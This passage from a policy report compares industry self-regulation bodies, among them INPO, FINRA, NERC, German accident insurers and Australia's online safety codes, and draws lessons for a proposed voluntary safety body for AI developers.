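Responsible Care did more for the chemical industry's reputation than for its pollution record. Judging by the share prices that Barnett and King tracked, the programme reassured investors even though they had no evidence that its members polluted less.

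### Nuclear power: inspection by other utilities

In March 1979 a minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned into a partial meltdown. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and badly designed instruments and alarms. Public support for nuclear power dropped from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026). That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after the utilities' fear that another accident at any one plant could shut down all the others.

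Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching the staff work and then presents its criticisms to the company's executives. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The ratings are kept from the public, but chief executives hear each other's at a private meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly must face peers whose own businesses depend on that plant's safety. The chemical industry also used embarrassment, but its executives compared forms that their own companies had filled in.

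A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. Federal rules require a reactor operator to carry about a billion dollars of property insurance if it can get it on reasonable terms. A utility could resign from INPO without breaking the law, but it would then have to find another insurer willing to cover a reactor.

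INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little about it. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president later told the company's board that its senior management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticism was far more specific and personal than a regulator's usually is, but the company acted on it only after the NRC had closed the plant.

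INPO is therefore voluntary in law, while its members' insurer and regulator make it very hard to leave or ignore.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 91 per cent in 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because all the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a common difficulty in evaluating self-regulation in concentrated industries, and it was one reason they studied the chemical industry.

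The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets and lose revenue whenever a reactor stops. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at these reactors did not get worse and improved on some measures.

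There have also been serious lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to its thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years.

Secrecy makes INPO's record harder to judge. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public. INPO's defenders say that plant staff speak more openly in confidence. This is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from testing whether plants with good ratings go on to have fewer problems. Rees studied INPO closely and thought it had greatly improved safety. His account of how it changed managers' behaviour is persuasive, but nobody can reliably measure the effect.

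### Offshore oil: standards written by a lobby

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, already wrote safety standards for the oil industry, and the government had copied its technical standards into dozens of federal rules. API was also the industry's main lobbyist in Washington.

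The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API) had compromised its safety standards. API regularly resisted rules that officials thought would make drilling safer, and the commission found that API's standards had drifted towards a level that almost every operator could easily meet. API published guidance on managing offshore safety in 1993, but the government made it compulsory only after the spill, 17 years later.

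A good safety system should at least bring problems to managers' attention. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of the rig owner's crew, taken a few weeks before the blowout, in which 46 per cent felt that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

The commission called for a stronger regulator and an industry safety institute that would police its own members. It discussed INPO at length as a model and wanted the institute to be independent of API. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe the proposed institute as a copy of Responsible Care and point out that there was no empirical evidence at the time that any such programme reduced accidents.

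In 2011 the offshore oil industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute. Its members share information about incidents and have outside auditors examine their safety management. The Center cannot stop a company from drilling. Federal rules now require every offshore operator to have similar audits, and the government has approved the Center to accredit the auditors, so part of its work now serves a legal requirement. The Center publishes its members' own incident figures, but researchers cannot use them to separate its effect from that of the stricter federal rules introduced at about the same time.

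### What the stronger case had

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded after | Bhopal | Three Mile Island | Deepwater Horizon |
| Members | Large chemical makers, with most firms outside | Every reactor operator | Some operators and contractors |
| Who checks | The firm itself; outside certifiers from 2005 | Teams with staff from other utilities | Outside auditors |
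| Pressure on a poor performer | Other chief executives | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Other members; the federal regulator acts separately |
| Measured results | No fall in emissions, perhaps fewer accidents early on | Large improvement, no comparison group | Members' own figures |

King and Lenox name three advantages that INPO had over Responsible Care: fewer companies, less competition between them, and a government regulator, the NRC. They suggest that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and have no reason to use the penalty against a competitor. INPO and the NRC shared this role, with INPO's borrowed engineers providing the knowledge and the NRC providing the independence and the power to punish.

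King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance and a forum in which members can change the rules. Such checks aren't enough by themselves, since Responsible Care added them in 2005 without any measurable gain. What inspectors look for probably matters as much as who they are. INPO's teams watch how people run a reactor, whereas a certifier who confirms that a company has a management system may learn little about how safe its plants are.

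Having a regulator alongside a voluntary body isn't enough either. The offshore oil industry had a regulator before 2010, but the regulator relied heavily on the American Petroleum Institute's standards and let companies decide whether to adopt the guidance on safety management.

These explanations fit the three cases, but so would several others. Only one case appears to have succeeded, and it differs from the others in at least four ways, so nobody can tell which difference mattered or whether all of them were needed. People also study INPO because they already think it succeeded.

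The problem is worse when disasters are rare. If an industry has a catastrophe once every 20 years on average and sets up a safety body that achieves nothing, the industry still has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the next 20 years without another catastrophe, and about a 14 per cent chance of getting through 40. Because industries usually set up these bodies just after a disaster, the following years are likely to look better whatever the body does.

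### Should AI developers copy INPO?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, thinks AI developers should learn from it. In an essay for Live Science, he argues that they too are hostages of one another, because one company's reckless release can pressure its rivals to follow, and a serious accident could taint them all. He wants developers to test each other's most advanced models before release, exchange safety information securely, agree limits on certain capabilities and let independent auditors check that everyone complies.

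He accepts that companies could use talk of safety to slow rivals or fend off binding rules, and says private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. He wants governments to require reporting and independent evaluation, with the state as enforcer in the background. INPO worked in much this way, though the arrangement is less voluntary than the comparison may suggest.

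Bhardwaj also concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a trained model. INPO always knew how many reactors there were and where to send its teams. An AI developer can use a powerful model internally before anyone outside the company knows it exists, so an AI body would first need to find out what there is to inspect.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, and they could usually pass the cost of safety improvements on to customers. A utility therefore lost nothing by helping another run its reactor better. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival would see what the company planned to release next. INPO survived when about half the reactors moved into competitive markets, which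 suggests that such a body can survive some competition. But those companies sold identical electricity from existing plants, and none of them could win the market by secretly developing a better reactor.

Much of INPO's advice also paid for itself, because a well-run reactor shuts down less often. The chemical industry's record suggests that this financial incentive matters a great deal. A voluntary AI body would probably do best with measures that also protect the developer, such as preventing the theft of its models, and worst when it asked a company to delay a profitable release. Even with a financial incentive, the owner of the Peach Bottom reactors ignored years of criticism until the NRC shut the plant. The three American developers planned in September 2026 to start their body without federal oversight, so at first it would have no agency with similar power behind it.

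## How do compulsory bodies under state supervision work?

A compulsory body has the legal power that INPO lacked, so a free rider cannot escape a fine by resigning. But it also gives competitors legal power over one another, which they may use to restrict competition. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, US industries wrote legally binding codes for themselves, and many used them to fix prices or limit output.

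### The industry codes of 1933

Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, hoping to stop the Depression's spiral of falling prices and wages. The Act let trade associations write "codes of fair competition". An association submitted its draft to a new federal agency, the National Recovery Administration, which held a hearing and took advice from boards for industry, labour and consumers. Once the president signed a code, it bound every firm in the industry. If an industry produced no code, the president could impose one. A committee drawn mostly from the industry then ran the code. Breaking it was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 a day. Firms that followed it were exempt from antitrust law.

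The agency approved more than 500 codes in less than two years, far more than its staff could study. Each code had to limit working hours, set minimum wages and recognise workers' right to organise. In return, many industries got control over prices. Some codes banned sales below cost. Others required firms to file their prices publicly and wait a few days before changing them, which gave rivals advance notice of any price cut.

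One code covered dealers who sold securities outside the stock exchanges. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* records that some 2,200 dealers approved the plan and 44 objected. The committee in charge helped customers by developing examinations to check that salesmen were qualified and trustworthy. But its regional officials also worked to stop dealers from offering discounts, which hurt customers.

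Small firms complained that big ones had written the codes to suit themselves, and in 1934 a review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow largely agreed. A judge in Jersey City jailed a tailor, Jacob Maged, for pressing a suit for 35 cents when New Jersey's version of the code required 40. But firms in many larger industries were ignoring their codes well before the Supreme Court struck down the Act in May 1935. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian later estimated that the New Deal's policies of raising both prices and wages explain about 60 per cent of the gap between output and its long-run trend during the weak recovery. Other economists dispute the size of this effect, but few defend the price controls.

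The codes failed as public policy partly because their supervisor had to rely on the industries for cost information. They also show why a safety body needs narrow powers. An AI body with the power to decide when its members release new models could restrict competition even if none of its rules mentioned prices.

### How US brokers came to need a licence from their own association

The securities dealers wanted to keep their organisation after the Court's ruling, so they negotiated a replacement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. They had some leverage because the SEC's trading division admitted it lacked detailed knowledge of their market. The resulting *Maloney Act* (1938) let an association of dealers register with the SEC and discipline its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in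 August 1939. It took the name FINRA in 2007, when it also became the main supervisor of firms that trade on the exchanges.

The Maloney Act kept the codes' method of enforcement but required the association's rules to protect investors. It also banned rules that fixed prices, commissions or minimum profits, which had been the codes' most profitable use.

Membership was still voluntary in law, but the association could forbid its members to give an outside dealer better terms than they gave the general public, so a dealer who stayed out had to buy from members at retail prices. Some 2,616 firms had joined by the end of 1939, according to *The Institution of Experience*, also from the SEC Historical Society. But about a thousand of the 5,785 registered brokers and dealers were still outside in 1962, and the SEC later had to set up a separate programme to regulate them itself.

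Congress did not generally require brokers to join a national securities association until 1983 (*Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, 2026). Today any broker or dealer registered with the SEC must belong to one, unless it trades only on an exchange where it is a member. FINRA is the only such association. The SEC (2023) narrowed the exemption further because some firms were using it while trading across several markets.

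The SEC's powers grew over the same period, mainly through amendments that Congress passed in 1975.

| | Under the Maloney Act of 1938 | Under current law |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Took effect after 30 days unless the SEC rejected it | Needs SEC approval, with exceptions such as fees |
| Existing rule | The SEC could strike it out, but could rewrite it only on four subjects, such as admission and the choice of officers | The SEC can add to it or delete from it on any subject |
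| Penalty during an appeal to the SEC | On hold until the SEC decided | In force unless the SEC suspends it |

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress passed the Maloney Act, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve and hoped never to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the SEC has since become directly involved, and that a private regulator tends to become a federal one in practice. The first two rows of the table support this. The third is evidence against it, because a penalty now normally applies while the firm waits for the SEC's review. FINRA changed its expulsion procedure in 2025, after an appeals court found that it probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

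### A FINRA rule from draft to penalty

FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually ask brokers, investors and others to comment on it, and then send it to the board. The board currently has 22 governors, of whom ten come from the industry, 11 represent the public and one is the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. Three of the industry seats are reserved for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms. If everyone votes, the ten industry governors cannot pass a rule by themselves.

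After the board approves the rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The U.S. Code's section *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the timetable. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings, and can extend this to 90. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the rule as approved.

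The SEC must approve any rule FINRA proposes that is consistent with the securities laws, so it cannot reject one merely because it would prefer a stricter one. It can, however, amend FINRA's rules itself. To do so, it must publish the proposed wording and its reasons and hear objections before adopting the amendment, which then becomes part of FINRA's rulebook. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC seldom does this. It is not possible to tell from the number of amendments whether the threat of amendment is usually enough or the SEC simply defers to FINRA.

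The next step is inspection. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,200 member firms and 970 examinations of firms chosen according to risk. If each of these examinations covered a different firm, FINRA examined about three in ten members that year. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern, such as a complaint.

Examiners let firms correct many small problems informally. Serious ones go to FINRA's enforcement staff, and most of the resulting cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, the case goes to a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive, or send the case back to FINRA.

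In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, suspended four, barred 187 people from the industry and suspended another 235. It disciplines mostly individuals, which it can do because it registers about 630,000 people as well as the firms they work for. A barred broker therefore cannot just move to a competitor. FINRA also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers in 2025 and, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, imposed $74.2 million in fines.

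If FINRA has no reasonable excuse for failing to enforce its rules, the SEC can also censure it, restrict its activities or revoke its registration. The SEC can remove FINRA's officers for serious failures.

### What the record shows about FINRA

FINRA costs taxpayers nothing, and about two thirds of its operating revenue comes from regulatory fees based on firms' income, trading and the number of people they register. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts planned operating expenses at $1,224 million, about 10 per cent less than the budget for 2025, and staff at 3,812, down from 4,382. FINRA leaves fines out of this budget so that it does not depend on punishing firms to cover its expenses.

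Firms must pay FINRA and cannot take their business to another association, which leads to complaints about cost. The Republican senator Bill Hagerty (2026) wrote to FINRA in March to object to a fee increase of $450 million through 2029. He noted that the number of firms had fallen by 34 per cent between 2006 and 2023, while pay and benefits averaged $233,500 per employee in 2023. The fall in the number of firms exaggerates the decline in FINRA's work, since the number of registered people fell by only about 4 per cent. FINRA answers in its budget summary that its revenue has grown about half as fast as its members' over 15 years. Neither comparison shows whether FINRA could do the same work for less.

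FINRA is also bringing fewer cases. A law firm counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026). The same firm found that total fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose by 77 per cent to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard, so neither figure is a good measure of how well it protects investors.

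Appeals can be very slow. The SEC took 11 years to cut one broker's fine from nearly $250,000 to $73,500 and lift his lifetime ban, according to *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the broker and tells the story from his side. A right of appeal does little for someone who is barred from his profession for 11 years while he waits.

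Compulsory membership and the Maloney Act's ban on price-fixing rules did not stop dealers from capturing FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. The worst episode came to light in 1994, when two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar. Quotes therefore moved in steps of 25 cents, which kept the gap between the buying and selling price wide and cost investors money. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had known of the problem and failed to act, and that dealers had too much influence over it. It censured the association, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on market surveillance and enforcement. Reform required outside researchers to expose the pricing and a supervisor with the power to force a change.

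State supervisors can miss misconduct too. A 2009 review commissioned by FINRA found that its predecessor had received several warnings between 2003 and 2005 that the Texas financier Allen Stanford was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted they had authority over the certificates. SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, but the SEC did not charge him until 2009. Investors lost billions of dollars despite the two layers of regulation.

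Nobody knows how American brokers would behave without FINRA, because nearly all of them must belong to it. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. This suggests too many offenders keep their registration, though misconduct could well be more common without a body that keeps records and can expel people.

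### Electricity: the members vote, and the agency cannot edit

American and Canadian utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-east. For almost four decades it wrote reliability rules that utilities followed voluntarily. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice because an alarm system had failed. The outage spread within hours and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

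A joint American and Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's rules, but NERC could not fine anyone for them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, which Congress did in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC first submitted, and those 83 became enforceable in June 2007. NERC thus started enforcement with a large body of rules that engineers had been using for years.

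NERC's members have much more say over a new standard than FINRA's do. Anyone can propose one. A team drawn mostly from the industry drafts it and publishes it for comment, and a pool of registered voters then decides. NERC divides these voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. For a standard to pass, at least three quarters of the pool must vote, and approval must average at least two thirds across the segments.

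Suppose generators dislike a standard that makes them protect their plants against cold. Voters in six segments take part, with at least ten in each, so every segment has equal weight. If only 20 per cent of generators approve but 90 per cent of voters approve in each of the other five segments, the average is (20 + 5 × 90)/6, or about 78 per cent, and the standard passes. If approval is 40 per cent in three segments and 90 per cent in the other three, the average is 65 per cent and it fails. A few hostile segments can therefore block a standard that one could not block alone. Many large utilities own transmission lines and power plants and also sell electricity, so they may vote in several segments.

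A board of independent trustees must then adopt the standard before NERC sends it to FERC. FERC can approve it or send it back, and must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but cannot write one itself.

After gunmen shot up a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013, FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard within 90 days, and NERC did. The draft covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC thought the word "widespread" was too vague and might let utilities leave out important sites. Unlike the SEC, FERC could not remove the word itself, so when it approved the standard in 2014, it ordered NERC to remove the word or find another solution. NERC then had to submit a second version.

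There were two main reasons for this arrangement. First, Congress thought that the engineers who run the grid knew more about it than FERC's staff. Second, the grid crosses the Canadian border, and Canadian provinces would be unlikely to accept rules written by a US federal agency. They can more easily adopt the standards of an organisation in which Canadian utilities vote. The second reason is more relevant to AI, which also crosses borders.

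The 2005 Act lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas slightly overstates the limits on FERC in writing that it cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately to an order. But FERC still cannot write the missing text itself. NERC has partly addressed this problem with a procedure that lets its trustees bypass the voters when the voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered. The trustees first used it in 2024, for a standard on how solar and wind plants should behave during a disturbance.

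Six regional organisations audit companies under NERC's oversight. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A company can appeal to FERC and then to a court. In 2019 NERC fined an unnamed utility $10 million for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards. Newspapers identified the utility as Duke Energy.

### Did compulsory standards make the grid more reliable?

The United States has had no cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the standards became compulsory. This is weak evidence that compulsory standards work, because such blackouts were already rare. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar found no fall in the frequency of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006, when the standards were voluntary, but nobody has shown convincingly how much making them compulsory changed that frequency. Most power cuts don't help answer the question either, because they start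 on local distribution lines, which NERC's standards do not cover. Outages caused by trees growing into high-voltage lines, the immediate trigger of the 2003 blackout, have become rare, and NERC has a compulsory standard for preventing them.

Cold-weather rules for power plants are a better test of whether compulsory standards work. In February 2011 a freeze shut down plants in Texas and forced operators to cut off customers. Staff of FERC and NERC recommended protecting plants against the cold, but NERC issued only a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a worse freeze shut down Texas plants again, often for the same reasons. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved compulsory winter standards that August, and the first took effect in 2023. Plants performed better during cold spells in January 2024 and January 2025, though these were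 less severe.

In the Texas case, ten years of voluntary guidance did not protect enough plants. The case also shows that a compulsory body can choose to issue only guidance. FERC could have ordered a standard after 2011 but did not do so in time.

### Germany: an insurer that writes the safety rules

Germany's Berufsgenossenschaften are accident-insurance bodies, each responsible for particular industries such as construction, chemicals or transport. They date from Bismarck's accident insurance law of 1884, and mergers have reduced the commercial ones to nine. A new company becomes a member automatically and cannot resign or choose a cheaper insurer.

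In return, employers are largely protected from lawsuits. A worker hurt on the job gets treatment, rehabilitation and, if necessary, a pension from the insurance body, whoever was at fault. The worker normally cannot sue unless the employer caused the injury on purpose, though the insurance body can recover its costs from a grossly negligent employer.

Only employers pay premiums. A company's premium is its payroll multiplied by its hazard class and by a rate. The hazard class reflects the cost of accidents in the company's line of work, and the rate covers the insurer's expenses for the year. If the rate were €2 for every €1,000 of payroll, a roofing company with a payroll of €1 million and a hazard class of 10 would pay €20,000, and an office with the same payroll and a hazard class of 0.5 would pay €1,000. The insurer can also add a surcharge or give a discount based on a company's own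 accidents.

Members of a German insurance body share the year's costs, so one company's accidents raise the premiums of the others. Firms in the five-firm example above also gained from a rival's compliance, but through a shared reputation, which is much harder to measure than shared costs. Calculating a hazard class requires a long record of accidents, so nobody could do it in the same way for a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

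Each body has an elected assembly and a smaller executive board, and in most bodies employers and insured workers hold equal numbers of seats. If a vote is tied, the members discuss the proposal and vote again, and the proposal fails if the second vote is also tied. Neither side can therefore weaken or tighten a safety rule without the support of at least one representative from the other.

The assembly adopts accident-prevention rules, which have the force of law for member companies and insured people. A body may make a rule only if it is necessary and state safety law does not already deal with the matter adequately. The federal labour ministry must approve each rule after consulting the German states. The insurance bodies have used this power less in recent years and have merged or withdrawn many older rules that duplicated state law.

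The insurer's inspectors can enter a workplace, order changes and stop dangerous work immediately. A company can challenge an inspector's order in court. Breaking a prevention rule can lead to a fine of up to €10,000, which is small for a large company. Premiums, the power to stop work and the risk of repaying the insurer after gross negligence probably matter more.

The number of reportable accidents per 1,000 full-time workers fell from around 50 in the early 1990s to under 20 in the early 2020s. Deaths at work also fell by more than half. The insurance bodies deserve some of the credit, but over the same decades many people moved from mines, factories and building sites into offices. Machines became safer, and state inspectors enforced a separate set of laws in the same workplaces. Accident rates fell across western Europe, including in countries without such bodies. Britain relies mainly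 on direct state inspection and has one of the lowest rates of fatal accidents in Europe.

Comparing industries within Germany would be more informative. The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work described how the butchers' insurance body began cutting premiums for companies that took specific safety measures. Accidents among butchers then fell faster than in industry generally. This supports using premiums as an incentive, but the evidence comes from one small industry and doesn't test whether a compulsory body does better than a state insurer offering the same discount.

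The body that decides whether a worker's illness came from the job also has a conflict of interest, because it uses employers' money to pay the claims it accepts. Workers' seats on the board and the right to go to court are meant to limit this conflict, but patients' lawyers have long complained that claims for occupational diseases are too hard to prove.

### The Netherlands: a compulsory body that lost its members' consent

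The Dutch product boards had a similar structure but no longer exist. A 1950 law allowed the government to set up public bodies for individual industries. Each product board covered a whole production chain, such as dairy from farm to shop. Employers' organisations and trade unions chose the board members. A board could pass regulations that bound every business in its sector if the government or the national Social and Economic Council approved them. It could also charge all these businesses a levy.

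The product boards did useful work on safety. When the Netherlands set out to reduce the heavy use of antibiotics in livestock, which encourages resistant bacteria, the boards made farmers register the antibiotics they gave their animals. Sales of antibiotics for livestock fell by more than half between 2009 and 2013. The boards were only part of the reason, since the government had set the target and public alarm about resistant bacteria was high. But they quickly applied the rule to every farm, including those that belonged to no association.

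Besides safety, the levy paid for research, marketing campaigns and the boards' own offices and staff. Farmers had to help pay for the advertising even if they thought it was useless. Those outside the recognised organisations had no real say in choosing the board that taxed them. Some businesses campaigned against the levies for years, and the liberal party VVD took up their cause. Parliament passed a motion in late 2011 to abolish the boards, and the coalition government formed in 2012 agreed. The last 17 product and industry boards closed at the start of 2015.

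The ministry of economic affairs took over the tasks it considered public, including food safety, animal health and the antibiotics rules. Much of the marketing and joint research passed to private organisations or stopped. Some of those organisations later asked the minister to require the whole sector to contribute to particular research programmes, so compulsory contributions returned, but only for individual programmes.

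Consent is not obviously stronger in Germany, where organisations often agree on exactly as many candidates as there are seats, so no ballot takes place. But a German employer who wanted to abolish the insurance bodies would also have to give up protection from lawsuits by injured workers. A Dutch farmer could vote for abolition and expect to save the levy while the state continued the safety work.

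## What can the state do when the firms cannot agree?

When employers and workers in a German insurance body tie twice on a safety rule, the proposal fails and companies carry on without it. If a government finds this unacceptable, its options, from weakest to strongest, are to call the parties together, send in a mediator, threaten to impose its own rule if they don't agree by a deadline, extend a partial agreement to firms that did not sign, or have an arbitrator decide.

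Suppose AI developers are negotiating how long outside testers should have with a new model before its release. A cautious group asks for 60 days and a hurried group offers 10. Privately, the cautious group would accept as few as 20 days rather than have no rule, and the hurried group would accept as many as 30. Both groups would therefore accept any period from 20 to 30 days, but neither knows the other's limit.

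### Convening and mediation

A government convenes talks by inviting the parties and setting an agenda. This helps when firms won't ask for talks themselves because they fear looking weak. But an invitation doesn't make failing to agree any worse for the firms, so talks can only help both groups find an agreement they would already accept.

A mediator can speak to each group in private, learn its limit and suggest 25 days without revealing either limit. If the cautious group insisted on at least 35 days and the hurried group on at most 25, no figure would satisfy both. The mediator could then only look for a trade on another issue, such as exempting minor updates from testing.

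In the United States, a federal agency can use a formal process called negotiated rulemaking. Under a 1990 law, it can form a committee of companies, trade associations, citizens' groups and its own staff to negotiate a regulation before proposing it. All members must agree, unless they unanimously choose a looser test. The agency normally proposes the agreed text, but the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that the agreement does not bind it. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because likely opponents would already have consented.

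Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both claims against 13 years of federal practice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the procedure most, took an average of about 2.8 years to complete a negotiated rule, compared with about 3.0 years for its rules in general. Opponents challenged six of its 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with only about a quarter of EPA rules overall. Coglianese suggests that formal negotiation can give people more to fight about, such as who gets a seat or, later, what the agreement meant.

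Twelve rules are a small sample, and agencies choose which rules to negotiate, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had championed the procedure, argued that many of the lawsuits were minor and that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that the promised benefits "remain unfulfilled". Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants and found those in negotiated rulemakings more satisfied with the process than those in ordinary ones, which is a benefit, but a much smaller one than supporters had promised.

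### Deadlines and backstop rules

A backstop rule is one the state will impose if the industry fails to produce an adequate rule by a deadline. Suppose the government credibly promises to require 45 days of testing if the developers cannot agree, a threat known as the shadow of hierarchy. The hurried group will then accept anything up to 45 days, but the cautious group will refuse anything less, since it can get 45 by letting the talks fail.

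| Chance that the state imposes 45 days | Least the cautious group will accept | Most the hurried group will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 32.5 days | 37.5 days |
| 100% | 45 days | 45 days |

The middle row assumes that each group gives every extra day the same weight. The more credible the government's threat to impose a rule, the less the groups have left to negotiate. If the government announces its exact rule in advance, the side that likes the rule is likely to stop compromising.

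### Australia's online safety codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 divided the internet industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and hosting. Industry associations drafted a code for each section on illegal material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, could register a code, which made it binding on every company in the section. If she found a code too weak, she could refuse it and write her own standard.

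In June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner registered five codes. She asked for a new version of the search engine code because search companies were adding generative AI, and three months later she registered a revised code that covered it. She refused the other two, which covered services such as private messaging and online file storage, because they did not "provide appropriate community safeguards" (eSafety Commissioner, 2023). She wanted a firmer commitment to find and remove known child abuse images.

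The regulator's replacement standards took effect in December 2024, 18 months after the refusal. They also covered some AI services that generate images or text, and websites that distribute AI models. She had to negotiate over these standards too. Apple and privacy groups had warned that an early draft threatened encryption, so she made clear that no company had to weaken it.

A second set of codes dealt with material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children. Since 9 March 2026, these codes have required AI chatbots available in Australia to keep pornography, extreme violence and content about self-harm and eating disorders from users under 18. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI, an association of internet companies, led the drafting of the AI code, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search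 engines*.

A week before the deadline, a Reuters review of the 50 most popular text-based AI products found that nine had introduced or announced age checks. Another 11 filtered the content for everyone or planned to block Australians, which would also comply. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps. ChatGPT, Claude and most other large assistants had started to prepare. None of the four companion chatbot services the Commissioner questioned had meaningful age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. A code can legally bind a small foreign company that has not acted on it and may not have heard of it.

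By then the government was already planning to take over the drafting. *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (Rickard, 2024) recommended that the Commissioner "hold the pen" and consult industry and others on her draft. Rickard expected this to be quicker and to save the associations time and money. The review also opposed treating compliance with a code as a complete defence, because companies would then have less reason to adopt better protections invented later. Reset.Tech Australia's *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people* reported a poll in which only 21 per cent of adults trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

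On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care to replace the codes. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. Duxbury objected that the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply. Detailed rules could fix that. In May, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) had proposed that the minister, or the Commissioner at the minister's direction, should write them. The existing codes and standards would serve as a baseline, so some of the industry's work may survive.

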